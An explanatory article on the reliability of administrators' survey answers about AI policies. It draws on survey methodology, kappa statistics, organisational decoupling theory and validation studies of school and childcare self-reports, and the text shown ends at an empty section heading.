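# How far administrators' survey answers about AI rules can be trusted as evidence of governance

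## What a survey answer about a rule can and cannot tell us

An administrator self-report is an answer that a manager or official gives on behalf of an institution about its rules or practices. Researchers, governments and trade bodies rely on such answers for much of what they know about AI rules in schools, hospitals, firms and public agencies, because sending a questionnaire to a thousand institutions costs far less than visiting them. Surveys ask questions such as "Does your organisation have a policy on AI?" and report the percentage who answer "yes", which readers tend to take as a measure of how well these institutions govern AI.

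A poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, is a typical case. More than 3,400 people working in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology responded. 38% reported a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, and 25% reported no active policy. Only 12% said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. Given these figures, some respondents may well have reported a formal policy without knowing how quickly anyone could stop the system it governs.

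### Five claims behind one "yes"

Suppose that a school district forbids its staff to enter pupils' names into chatbots, and that an official there answers "yes" to a question about AI policy. A reader could take the answer to mean any of these things:

1. A rule exists: someone with authority over the district's schools has made a decision.
2. The rule is written and binding, so that a teacher who ignores it breaches an obligation and does not merely pass over advice.
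3. Staff know the rule.
4. Staff follow the rule.
5. The rule has its intended effect: fewer pupils' names reach outside companies.

A rule can exist without staff knowing it, and staff who know it may not follow it or achieve its purpose. Teachers may find the rule unworkable, or they may obey it to the letter and still paste in essays that make the pupil identifiable. Staff may also avoid entering names out of ordinary caution in a district with no rule at all. The official's "yes" establishes the reported policy, which is the rule an institution says it has. Finding out the enacted policy, which is what people there actually do under that rule, takes different evidence. A document can settle whether a rule exists and how it reads, but someone has to ask staff whether they know it, and watch them or inspect records to learn whether they follow it. Measuring the rule's effect requires a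 comparison with places or periods that lack it.

Survey designers can narrow the meaning of a "yes" in advance. In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *School Policy and Environment District Questionnaire* (2006), a survey of school health rules, interviewers first defined "policy" as a law, rule, regulation, administrative order or similar mandate from the school board or another local agency with authority over the schools. Respondents were to report what the district required and leave out recommendations and non-binding guidance, unless a question specifically asked about them. For some topics, such as warning parents before a pesticide application, respondents chose between "require", "recommend" and "neither". An official who reported a ban on student smoking then had to say whether it covered buildings, grounds, buses and events off campus.

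CDC also told district officials to disregard what individual schools did, because it collected that information from the schools. *Overview and Summary*, by Kann, Brener and Wechsler, reports that the 2006 study put its district questions to a nationally representative sample of 538 districts, by telephone or mail, and interviewed school personnel separately. A district's "yes" in this survey is therefore fairly precise evidence of a binding rule, but by design it does not measure what schools did. The answers were still somewhat loose, because a district that merely ordered each school to write its own policy counted as having a district-wide requirement, and officials were to answer for the general policy even if the district sometimes granted waivers.

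Most surveys about AI define their terms less precisely. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked employees in 47 countries whether their organisation had set a policy "or provided guidance" on generative AI at work. Some 41% reported a policy or guidance on its use, 6% a ban and 34% neither, while 19% did not know. An employer that had only circulated a page of tips would count as a "yes" in this survey and a "no" under CDC's definition. The 41% is close to ISACA's 38%, but the two surveys asked different kinds of respondents about different things.

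### Two meanings of "policy gap"

Writers on AI governance use "policy gap" in two senses. Some mean that people use AI where no rule exists. Others mean that a rule exists but people do not follow it. This second sense is the policy-practice gap, the difference between reported policy and enacted policy. The distinction matters because writing a rule fixes the first problem but can immediately create the second.

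The employee survey by University of Melbourne and KPMG contains evidence that AI rules are sometimes absent and sometimes broken. A third of employees reported no policy, although 58% said they used AI at work at least every few months, and 70% of those who used it relied on free public tools. Almost half of the employees who use AI admitted to using it in ways that break their organisation's policies, for example by uploading sensitive company information to a public tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, a press release on the same research, gives the figure for breaches as almost half of "employees", omitting the restriction to those who use AI. Since 27% of employees never use AI at work, the share of all employees who admitted breaches is nearer to a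 third.

Such conduct was more common where a rule existed. The rate was 67% among employees who reported a ban on generative AI and 56% among those who reported a policy guiding its use, compared with 33% among those who reported no policy and 38% among those unsure. The researchers conclude that a policy does not guarantee compliance and that outright bans may be ineffective. The figures support the first conclusion but are much weaker evidence for the second, because they cover only people who use AI. Where an employer has banned generative AI, an employee who uses it for work is already breaking the rule, and any colleague whom the ban deterred from using AI altogether is not counted. Employers may also have imposed bans because their staff were already careless. The researchers warn that even anonymous answers may understate misuse because of social desirability bias, the tendency to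 give answers that make the respondent or the institution look good.

An administrator's "no" is thus fairly direct evidence that a rule is missing. A "yes" leaves the size of any policy-practice gap open.

### One person answering for an organisation

The employees in that survey described their own conduct, but an administrator who answers for a hospital or a school district is what survey researchers call a key informant, one person asked to describe a whole organisation. In a chapter on surveys of civil servants, the World Bank uses "referent" for whatever a question refers to, and cautions that the organisation is not always the most useful referent, even when the researcher wants to learn about the organisation.

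Survey questions are harder to answer accurately the further they are from the informant's own experience. A hospital director knows whether she signed an AI policy, but she has to rely on complaints, meetings and general impressions to judge whether the night staff follow it. Covering many subjects in one survey adds to the problem. The CDC district questionnaire has 133 numbered questions, on subjects from bullying to mould and school buses, and few officials can know them all well. CDC estimated that a response would take 40 minutes on average, including the time to search existing records, which is about 18 seconds per question for someone who skips none.

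A survey answer about an organization can depend on who gives it. For *The reliability of survey assessments of characteristics of medical clinics*, Marsden, Landon and Wilson (2006) surveyed 330 clinicians and medical directors in 91 American clinics that treated people with HIV. They asked about quality-improvement work, priorities in care and barriers to good care, then separated the differences between clinics from the differences between people in the same clinic. For many measures, people in the same clinic differed so much that the answers distinguished poorly between clinics, and the researchers concluded that most measures required several informants to be adequately reliable. Directors were occasionally more optimistic than clinicians, but this does not show that managers generally are.

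*An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* notes that many fields still survey single chief executives or senior managers, although earlier work had found their reliability limited, especially on complex matters. *What drives key informant accuracy?* (2012) tries to establish when a second source is most needed, drawing on 127 studies that had supplemented key informants with other data and on eight further data sets with several informants per organisation. Whether an organisation has a document setting out its AI rules is about as simple a question as a survey can include, but whether its workforce follows them is a complex matter on which a single informant is a weak source.

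### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measure: the same respondent, or two respondents in the same place, give the same answer. Validity is its truth: the answer matches the facts. Everett Jones, Brener and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of the 2020 School Health Profiles Principal and Lead Health Education Teacher Questionnaires*, tested reliability by having 50 American principals complete the same CDC questionnaire twice, no more than 60 days apart. They excluded principals who reported that school policies or programmes had changed in between. Their yardstick was Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

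κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of respondents who gave the same answer both times, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how common "yes" was. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The principals' mean kappa over 191 items was 0.49, and 60.7% of items reached at least the "moderate" band, which begins at 0.41. Thirty-four lead health education teachers answered a separate questionnaire on health education. Their mean kappa was 0.65, and 91.1% of items reached at least the moderate band. A plausible reason for the teachers' higher agreement is that they were describing work they did themselves.

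Kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. On both occasions, 98% of principals said that their school prohibited harassment over sexual orientation or gender identity, yet kappa was −0.02. This would happen if one principal answered "no" the first time and a different one did the second. Agreement would then be 48 out of 50, or 96%, slightly below the 96.08% expected by chance (0.98² + 0.02²).

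Other low kappa values reflect real inconsistency. The share of principals who reported a ban on advertising sweets, fast food or soft drinks on school grounds rose from 54.0% to 79.6%, with a kappa of 0.28. The sample was so small that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the researchers did not count the change as statistically significant. Still, at least about a quarter of the principals must have changed their answers about a rule that, as far as they reported, had stayed the same. Each of them gave one wrong answer, unless they read the question differently the second time.

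Consistent answers can still be wrong. A principal who mistakenly believes that a rule exists will report it twice, and kappa will count the two answers as agreement. Everett Jones and colleagues state that they tested reliability, not validity, and that testing validity would require access to school records. A validation study checks survey answers against a better measure of the same thing, such as records or observation.

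### Sensitivity and specificity

Validation studies commonly separate two kinds of wrong answers by measuring sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of institutions following a rule that report following it. Specificity is the share of institutions not following the rule that report not following it. The following table uses 100 invented institutions whose conduct an observer has checked.

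| | Administrator answers "yes" | Administrator answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution follows the rule | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Institution does not follow the rule | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Of the 50 institutions that follow the rule, 45 say they do, so sensitivity is 90%. Of the 50 that don't, 30 say they don't, so specificity is 60%. In the survey, 65% of institutions would appear to follow the rule, when the true figure is 50%. The error comes mostly from low specificity, as one would expect if administrators rarely forget a rule they enforce but often claim to enforce one they don't.

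Errors can also cancel out. If 10 institutions in each row had given the wrong answer, the survey would still have reported the correct 50%, while misdescribing 20 institutions. A national estimate could still be accurate, but a parent or regulator who wanted to know about one school would be misled in one case out of five.

The figures also depend on which claim the observer checks. If all 65 institutions that answered "yes" had a written rule on file and none of the other 35 did, the answers would identify which institutions have a written rule with perfect sensitivity and specificity, but they would still be poor evidence of what staff do.

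### The safety frameworks of AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models also describe their own rules, in published policies called safety frameworks. These set out how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do about the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of a framework as a set of "if-then commitments", under which the developer applies stated safeguards or holds a model back if tests show that it has reached a stated level of dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability,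 but only eight set out conditions for halting development. The policies are public, so anyone can check that they exist and read them, which a survey of schools does not usually allow. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether employees ran the promised tests and whether managers acted on the results. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that external assessments of compliance remained limited, in part because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce and no standardised external audits existed. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, separately requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. An outsider can confirm only the writing and publishing, and must rely largely on the company's own reports for the rest.

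## Why institutions may report more than they do

An official may report that staff follow an AI rule when they do not, perhaps to hide the truth or perhaps because the questionnaire should have gone to someone else. Getting better answers depends on knowing the reason, because a promise of anonymity may persuade an official to admit a failing but will not help one who does not know about it. Sociologists, psychologists and survey statisticians have each studied part of the problem, and their explanations imply different patterns of error.

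### Rules kept for outside audiences

Decoupling means keeping a formal rule for outside audiences while daily work goes on without it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, set out the idea to explain why organisations have so many rules they do not use. They proposed that organisations adopt departments, job titles and written policies to coordinate work, but also because public opinion, the law and important supporters treat these structures as proper. Most theorists of the time emphasised coordination, but Meyer and Rowan pointed to research showing that people in organisations often broke rules and left decisions unimplemented. Formal structures bring legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, even if they do nothing for the work itself. A recognised procedure also helps an organisation fend off claims of negligence.

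General rules often suit particular cases badly. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is a government curriculum that does not fit a school's pupils. Enforcing the curriculum strictly might make the teaching worse, but openly dropping it would damage the school's standing. The school can avoid both problems by keeping the curriculum on paper, leaving the teaching to the teachers and inspecting very little. Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly in organizations such as schools, research units and government agencies, whose output is harder for outsiders to judge than a car. Much AI use is also hard for outsiders to judge. A parent, for example, cannot see whether a teacher has typed a pupil's name into a chatbot.

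If the theory is right, organisations in the same field will have similar written policies but different practices. A survey that counts policies could then show nearly uniform governance even where practices differ widely. Respondents may also believe their answers. Meyer and Rowan describe a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which managers and staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and overlook signs that they are not. A head teacher with a rule on file and no reported breaches may honestly say that teachers follow it. Decoupling explains why policy and practice differ, but the survey answer is wrong only if the official does not know about the gap or chooses to hide it.

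The 1977 paper is theoretical, but later researchers found the pattern in real companies. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, studied large American corporations that adopted programmes to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing companies to show that they controlled their managers. Over six years, some corporations carried out their programmes, while others kept them largely symbolic. Researchers can check share buybacks because the spending appears in a company's accounts, but few AI rules leave records that outsiders can check so easily.

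Institutions can decouple policy from practice without intending to. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When firms responded locally, without coordination across the company, the response was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. A manager may therefore leave a gap out of a survey answer either to conceal it or because they have no clear idea that it exists.

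### Rules followed without the intended effect

Staff can also follow a rule faithfully without achieving its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, as distinct from a gap between policy and practice. They argue from a review of earlier research that demands for accountability and transparency have pushed organisations to bring practice into line with policy, so the means-ends gap is now the more common of the two. This may be less true of AI rules, because many are too new for outsiders to have pressed hard for proof that anyone follows them.

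Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve every patient note drafted by AI, and the doctors approve each one within seconds without reading it. An administrator who reports that doctors approve every note is telling the truth, and the approval log will confirm it. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the doctors are catching errors. A franker administrator or a more complete log would not correct that mistake. Someone would have to test the outcome, for example by planting errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many the doctors found.

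*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes a similar point about research on corporate social responsibility, which has concentrated on whether companies carry out their programmes and now needs to examine how those programmes affect society and the environment. Bromley and Powell add that where the link between means and ends is unclear, attempts to monitor it make organisations more complex, keep them in constant reform and often divert resources from their main goals. A survey that awards points for committees and review procedures could therefore give an institution a higher score each year without measuring whether its rules work.

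### Answers that make the respondent look good

Research on social desirability bias began with individuals describing themselves. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed studies of misreporting on subjects such as illicit drugs, abortion and sexual behaviour. They found that misreporting is quite common and largely situational, depending on the survey's design and on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties.

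Misreporting on sensitive questions runs mostly in one direction, because people with nothing to hide have little reason to do it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite a meta-analysis in which 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-reported their drug use, and early American election studies in which respondents over-reported voting by 10 to 15 percentage points. They also note that validation studies have documented such distortion in only a small number of cases. If institutions misreport in the same way, those that have the practice a survey asks about would usually say so (high sensitivity), but many that lack it would also claim to have it (low specificity).

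The psychologist Delroy Paulhus separated two forms of the bias in 1984, according to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*. MHS, a test publisher that sells a questionnaire measuring both, defines self-deceptive enhancement as a tendency to give honest but inflated self-descriptions, and impression management as a tendency to inflate them because of the context. A compliance manager who tells a regulator that all is well but tells a colleague about the breaches is managing an impression. A manager who gives both of them the same rosy account, and believes it, is self-deceived. Confidentiality might change the first manager's survey answers, but it would probably have little effect on the second's.

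Questionnaires designed to detect the bias do not reliably distinguish people who exaggerate their virtues from people who have them, a problem the lab describes as unsolved. Similarly, a hospital that reports full compliance may really comply. The lab has turned instead to an "overclaiming" technique, in which researchers ask people how familiar they are with a list of items, some of which do not exist. A survey of administrators could similarly list an invented AI guideline, although an official who claimed to follow it might have confused it with a real one.

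Both forms also seem to operate in workplace surveys. In two studies, Hausdorf, Risavy and Stanley (2011), in *Interpreting organizational survey results*, found that employees answered items about themselves more positively than items about others. The second study suggested that they did so both to feel better about themselves and to look better to others. The manager who wrote an AI rule may take a question about compliance with it as a question about her own work, while a colleague in another department may take it as a question about other people.

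### Speaking for an organisation

The World Bank's chapter on surveys of civil servants, in *The Government Analytics Handbook*, reports experiments in Romania and Guatemala that varied whether questions asked about respondents themselves or their organisation. Asking about the organisation may have reduced socially desirable answers, particularly on highly sensitive subjects. But where the behaviour is uncommon, respondents may not know enough to answer.

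An official who issues an institution's official reply has more to lose than those civil servants, who were not replying officially for their employers. The risk is greater if the survey organisers publish the answers under the institution's name, as can happen with AI developers. Regulators, customers and journalists can then act on what they read, and Tourangeau and Yan found that respondents try to avoid such reactions from "third parties". The institution may also have its lawyers vet the reply. A careful lawyer would presumably strike out anything that someone could later prove false, and would prefer a statement about a document to one about conduct. "Our policy requires a review before release" is safer than "we review every model before release", but a hurried reader, or a researcher who codes both as "yes", will miss the difference.

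### How an institution produces an answer

An answer can also go wrong before anyone thinks about appearances. Willimack and Nichols (2010), in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*, described how companies fill in forms for the US Census Bureau, where both researchers worked. In 1998–99 the bureau's staff approached 37 large American companies and interviewed groups of employees at 30 of them. The resulting model has eight steps, given here with the question that each would raise in a survey about an AI rule:

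1. Forming a record or memory: has anyone recorded whether staff follow the rule?
2. Selecting a respondent: who ends up with the questionnaire?
3. Assessing priorities: how much time does that person give it?
4. Comprehension: what does the respondent take "policy" or "follow" to mean?
5. Retrieval: can the respondent find the records, or a colleague who knows?
6. Judgement: is what the respondent found good enough to answer with?
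7. Communication: does the answer fit the boxes on the form?
8. Release: who approves the reply, and do they change it?

At these companies, the form went first to the person named on the mailing label, who did not necessarily complete it. Companies often assigned it to someone experienced, but sometimes to a new employee as training. Many of the staff had been in their jobs for only a year or two. They ranked requests from management and investors first, Census Bureau surveys fifth, and other requests from outside government sixth and last. A university's questionnaire on AI would presumably fall into this last group.

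Knowledge was scattered too. Companies kept the data they needed to run the business, satisfy regulators or meet accounting standards, and many had no record of which county each of their sites was in. A record helped only if the respondent knew about it and had access to it. The person authorized to release an answer did not always know it. When a figure was missing, respondents estimated it rather than leave the box blank, for example by dividing revenue among sites in proportion to payroll. An official asked how many staff follow an AI rule could just as easily substitute the number who completed the training. Respondents also used their previous replies as a guide, which kept the figures consistent between surveys but carried old errors forward.

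Vague terms also caused problems. The Census Bureau used "establishment" to mean a business presence at one physical location, but some companies took it to mean a whole division. When accountants were unsure what a question meant, they used the definitions in standard accounting rules, which were usually the right ones. Officials answering questions about AI have no equally settled definitions, even for "policy".

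Before survey answers were released, senior staff at some companies compared them with annual reports and stock-market filings to keep what the company told outsiders consistent. This check is useful for revenue figures because outside auditors examine a listed company's annual accounts. For an AI rule, it may only make the survey answer match what the company has already announced. Agreement between a company's survey answer and its website is therefore weak confirmation, because one may be copied from the other.

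Willimack and Nichols nevertheless thought well of the people who complete these forms. They judged that answers were likely to be good where a question matched standard accounting concepts, the data were accessible and the company could reconcile them with public information. This is a reason to trust some administrator self-reports, such as those on whether a written policy exists. However, the researchers chose the companies by judgement, so the findings do not generalise statistically. They also relied on employees' descriptions of their own diligence, given in meetings that a senior Census Bureau executive attended. *The multidimensional integral business survey response model* (Bavdaz, 2010) likewise describes knowledge of what causes errors in business surveys as limited.

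### Why some institutions may claim too little

Fear of liability can make an institution report less than it does. A hospital whose staff follow an AI rule in nearly every case may refuse to say that they follow it, since a single documented exception would make the statement false. Its lawyers may settle for "partly" or send no reply. In a count of "yes" answers, the hospital would look the same as one with no rule, and institutions with careful legal review could appear worse governed than careless ones. Institutions may also decline to answer for practical reasons. Some of the companies that Willimack and Nichols describe refused voluntary surveys because managers did not want to spend resources on them.

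Staff may also come to follow a rule that was adopted only for show. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) studied a sales organisation that was introducing an algorithmic technology. People who did not want the change pretended to comply, and their pretence unintentionally led to the technology's full implementation. One case doesn't show how often pretence ends this way, but it does complicate checking survey answers. If an inspector finds staff following a rule a year after the survey, the administrator's answer may still have been false when given.

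The people asking may sometimes want only a document. Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, question decoupling theory's usual assumption that policymakers want organisations to do what they ask. If both sides understand that a regulator's question concerns paperwork, an official who answers "yes" because the paperwork exists has deceived nobody. A researcher who later uses that answer to measure conduct introduces the error.

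### Telling the explanations apart

Ignorance and impression management can produce similar survey results, but not for every kind of rule. Let p be the share of institutions that follow a rule. If officials are ignorant and a share e of them give the wrong answer, whatever the truth, the survey will show:

reported share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If every institution that follows the rule says so, and a share m of the others falsely claim to, it will show:

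reported share = p + (1 − p)m

If e and m are both 20%, a rule that 20% of institutions follow will have a reported share of 32% under ignorance and 36% under impression management, a difference too small for most surveys to detect. For a rule that 80% follow, the figures are 68% and 84% respectively. Ignorance makes common practices look rarer than they are, while impression management inflates the reported share of both common and rare practices. Researchers can therefore best distinguish the two by asking about rules that most institutions actually follow.

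This comparison assumes that uninformed officials err equally in both directions, but those who share the confidence Meyer and Rowan describe will tend to assume compliance, so their errors will resemble impression management. Changing who sees the answers should help separate the two, because officials have less reason to manage impressions in a confidential survey, while confident officials will give the same answer. To test for vague wording, researchers can define the terms and check whether informants in the same institution then agree. More than one cause can operate in the same survey, so the table shows the pattern to expect when one dominates.

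| Explanation | Answers about whether a rule exists | Answers about whether staff follow it | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Mostly true, if the official can find the document | Errors in both directions, mainly on practices the official cannot see | People who see the practice answer more accurately |
| Self-deception or misplaced confidence | Mostly true | Errors towards "yes" | Confidentiality changes little |
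| Impression management | Errors towards the required answer, fewer where outsiders can ask for the document | Errors towards the required answer | Answers become less favourable when confidential |
| Decoupling of policy from practice | True | False "yes" | Documents support the answer and observation contradicts it |
| Decoupling of means from ends | True | True | Observation supports the answer, but outcomes do not improve |
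| Vague wording | Informants disagree | Informants disagree | Disagreement shrinks when the question is specific |
| Fear of liability | True but narrowly worded, or missing | False "no", "partly" or no answer | Answers become more favourable when confidential |

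## Studies that check administrators' answers against observation and records

Public health researchers have tested administrators' answers by sending observers to check them. Their studies concern food, exercise, drinking water and medical care, not AI. But the people they questioned were in much the same position as an official asked about a school district's AI rule, because they answered for a whole institution, partly about things other people did out of their sight.

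### What 42 principals reported about their canteens

Nathan, Wolfenden and colleagues (2013), in *Validity of a self-report survey tool measuring the nutrition and physical activity*, compared principals' answers with what trainee teachers saw in primary schools in New South Wales, Australia. In late 2010 they interviewed 384 of a region's 403 principals by telephone, for about 20 minutes each. Trainee teachers on ten-week placements at some of these schools were told at the outset which practices to look for. The researchers questioned them in the ninth week, away from the school. The trainees did not know what the principal had answered. This produced 42 matched pairs of principal and trainee answers, though in seven schools a deputy or assistant principal answered instead of the principal.

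The state restricted the sale in government schools of some sugary drinks and foods high in saturated fat, sugar or salt, such as confectionery and fried food. No principal reported that the canteen sold deep-fried food, regular soft drinks or chocolate-coated ice creams. The trainees reported deep-fried food in 13 of the 42 schools (31%), soft drinks in 10 (24%) and chocolate-coated ice creams in 9 (21%).

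Some of these sales may have been legal, because a third of the schools were Catholic or independent and the published results do not separate them from the government schools. But if the trainees were right, the principals' answers were wrong whether or not the restrictions applied. The sample of 13 schools is also small. Even if one in five principals of such schools would normally admit to selling fried food, about one in 18 samples of that size would contain no admissions.

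### Good scores for answers that missed everything

Percent agreement is the share of schools in which the principal and the observer gave the same answer. For deep-fried food it was 29 out of 42, or 69%, and in all 29 schools both had answered "no". This is weak evidence that the principals' answers were accurate, because principals who answered "no" automatically would have agreed with the observer just as often.

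Kappa, the statistic that Everett Jones and colleagues used to compare principals' first and second answers, corrects for this. The principals answered "no" in 100% of schools and the trainees in 69%, so the agreement expected by chance is 1.00 × 0.69 + 0 × 0.31 = 0.69. Kappa is therefore:

κ = (0.69 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 0

Whenever one side gives the same answer everywhere and the other does not, kappa comes out at 0, however high the raw agreement. Many researchers consider this too harsh for practices that are very common or very rare, and use a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa instead. It sets chance agreement at one half, so for a yes/no question:

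adjusted κ = (pₒ − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2pₒ − 1

The adjusted kappa is percent agreement put on a different scale, so it adds no information. For soft drinks, 76% agreement becomes an adjusted kappa of 0.52.

| Sold in the canteen | Trainees reporting it | Principals reporting it | Agreement | Ordinary kappa | Adjusted kappa | Kappa published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-fried food | 13 | 0 | 69% | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
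| Regular soft drinks | 10 | 0 | 76% | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Chocolate-coated ice creams | 9 | 0 | 79% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Nathan and colleagues planned to publish the adjusted figure for practices found in at least 75% or fewer than 25% of schools, and ordinary kappa for the rest. Soft drinks were found in just under 25% of schools, and their adjusted figure counts as "moderate" agreement on the usual scale. Deep-fried food was found in more than 25%, and its ordinary kappa was 0. The scores differed even though no principal had reported either product at a school where a trainee had seen it.

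If every administrator denies a practice that some institutions have, agreement is higher the rarer the practice is. When a share q of institutions have it, agreement is 1 − q and adjusted kappa is 1 − 2q. A practice found in 5% of institutions therefore gives 95% agreement and an adjusted kappa of 0.90, even though no administrator reported it. In a similar case from the Australian data, trainees at three schools reported chocolate-coated ice creams at fundraising events and no principal did. Agreement was 93% and adjusted kappa was 0.86, which counts as "almost perfect" on the usual scale.

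The study's main result is that almost 70% of the items (27 of 39) reached at least moderate agreement. The 39 exclude 26 items about vending machines, which none of the schools had. The researchers published adjusted kappa for those 27 items and ordinary kappa for the other 12, all of which fell short of "moderate".

A Californian study of school drinking water shows why there is still a good case for some adjustment. Hecht, Grumbach and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of a survey to examine drinking-water access, practices and policies*, visited 24 schools and found no water pitchers or dispensers in any classroom. Administrators at 23 of the schools had correctly reported none, and one had wrongly reported some. Agreement was 96% and kappa was 0.00. Kappa was also 0 for the Australian fried food, where the principals had missed all 13 cases. Readers need the counts behind the score to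 tell these situations apart. Neither percent agreement nor either form of kappa shows that, for the three canteen products, no principal reported a sale that a trainee had seen.

Averages over many questions can mislead too. In 2019, researchers sent a 76-item survey on school health rules to 655 Chicago schools, then audited seven of those that replied. They judged the answers accurate for 64 items, or 84.2%. But they counted an item as inaccurate only if the audits contradicted the answers at more than half of the schools, so up to three of the seven schools could have been wrong about an item that passed. If the auditors checked all 76 items at all seven schools, the share of individual answers that were correct could have been anywhere from 48% to 91%. Only seven of the 23 schools invited to be audited agreed, and schools that were confident of their answers may have been more willing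 to take part.

### Ignorance, concealment or mistaken observers

Nathan and colleagues suggest that principals struggled to recall what their canteens sold because canteens stock many products and often change them. Other answers in the survey support this. The published percentages imply that 17 of 29 principals (59%) reported selling potato crisps where trainees had seen them on sale, and 7 of 13 (54%) did so where trainees had not, so the principals' answers were almost no help in identifying which canteens sold crisps. Principals also did badly on matters outside the food restrictions. Only 7% reported that pupils could use televisions, computers or other small screens at break times, against 64% of trainees. Trainees reported that ten canteens sold diet soft drinks, but none of those canteens' principals did, although the state's limits on drinks concerned sugary ones.

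But principals who were simply guessing should have erred in both directions, and on fried food they did not. None of the 29 whose canteens apparently sold no fried food reported any. On confectionery, 13 of 18 principals failed to report it where trainees had seen it, while only 3 of 24 reported it where trainees had not. The errors on vegetables also made the schools look better. In 15 of the 16 schools where the trainee reported no vegetables in the canteen, the principal said it sold them. The interviews took place during a large regional programme to prevent child obesity, so the principals very likely knew which answers the researchers hoped to hear.

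The trainees could also have been wrong. They answered from memory, and each school had only one, so nobody could check one trainee's account against another's. A trainee might easily overlook the vegetables in a sandwich, which would explain some of the 15 disagreements. A trainee is less likely to have reported a product that wasn't there, but could have mistaken oven-baked nuggets for fried ones, or a diet drink for a regular one. Still, the principals could all be right about fried food only if the trainees were wrong in all 13 schools.

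Misplaced confidence fits these figures best. A principal who knows that the state restricts fried food but has never checked the canteen kitchen will probably answer "no" in good faith. The study cannot rule out deliberate concealment, which could produce the same answers on fried food, but eight principals did report selling confectionery, which the state also restricted. Principals were even more forthcoming about fundraising, where 31% of principals reported selling confectionery, compared with 12% of trainees, and 17% reported selling soft drinks, compared with 7%.

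This reversal has a fairly innocent explanation. The question about fundraising set no time limit, so a principal may have had the whole year in mind, while a trainee had seen only nine weeks. Nathan and colleagues add that principals are likely to remember what was sold at fundraising events because they have to approve them and the events take place only once or twice a term. A principal could therefore know about the sweets sold at the school fair without knowing much about those sold in the canteen.

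### Things that stay where they are

The principals answered most accurately about fixed facilities and regular events. They agreed with the trainees about playground markings in 90% of schools, and about whether pupils had organised physical activities at break in every school. Only 10% of schools offered these activities, so both groups must have identified the same few schools. That is much stronger evidence of accuracy than full agreement about something every school has. The researchers attributed the accuracy to the facilities being permanent and the activities being regular and visible.

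Hecht and colleagues also checked administrators' answers about drinking water in schools. They interviewed administrators by telephone for 15 to 20 minutes, then visited the schools. For 81% of the items about where pupils could get free water, bottled water or sports drinks, agreement between the interviews and the observations had a kappa above 0.60. Administrators were less accurate about the number of drinking fountains and whether they had filters. They reported an average of 16.5 fountains per school, while observers counted 22.7. Many also reported filters on fountains that had none, probably because filters are usually out of sight.

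Staff behaviour is much harder to report than equipment. Benjamin, Neelon and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, sent observers to 69 child care centres in North Carolina for a day each. They measured how well directors' answers agreed with the observations using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close. Agreement was 0.77 on fixed play equipment and 0.78 on soft-drink vending machines, but 0.04 on how often staff talked to the children about healthy food and 0.08 on how staff encouraged them to eat. Some of this gap arises because the directors described normal practice, while the observers saw a single day.

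In *Validity of a measure to assess healthy eating and physical activity policies*, Dodds, Wyse and colleagues (2014) reduced that problem by having staff at 42 Australian childcare services complete the survey on the day of the visit. The staff member in charge of a room agreed with the observer 94% of the time on whether educators had led a structured physical activity. Agreement fell to 54% on whether such activity took up at least 30 minutes, and to 53% on whether educators had led activities to develop "fundamental movement skills". Random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. These respondents worked in the rooms they were describing, so distance from the activities cannot explain their errors. Reporting that something happened is evidently easier than reporting how long it lasted or whether it met a technical definition.

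Errors in reported durations can also make respondents look better. Ward, Mazzucca and colleagues (2015), in *Use of the Environment and Policy Evaluation and Observation*, observed 50 child care centres in North Carolina for four days each. Depending on the day, teachers reported leading an average of 23 to 42 minutes of physical activity, while observers recorded 8 to 12. Teachers reported that children spent 25 to 38 minutes seated, while observers recorded 48 to 54.

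Ward and colleagues are nonetheless wary of treating observation as the truth. Their observers usually left during nap time and could not see equipment stored in other rooms. For most items, the observations varied from day to day about as much as the staff's reports did. The researchers would not recommend either version of their instrument for licensing a centre or deciding its funding.

### Whether a rule exists and what is in it

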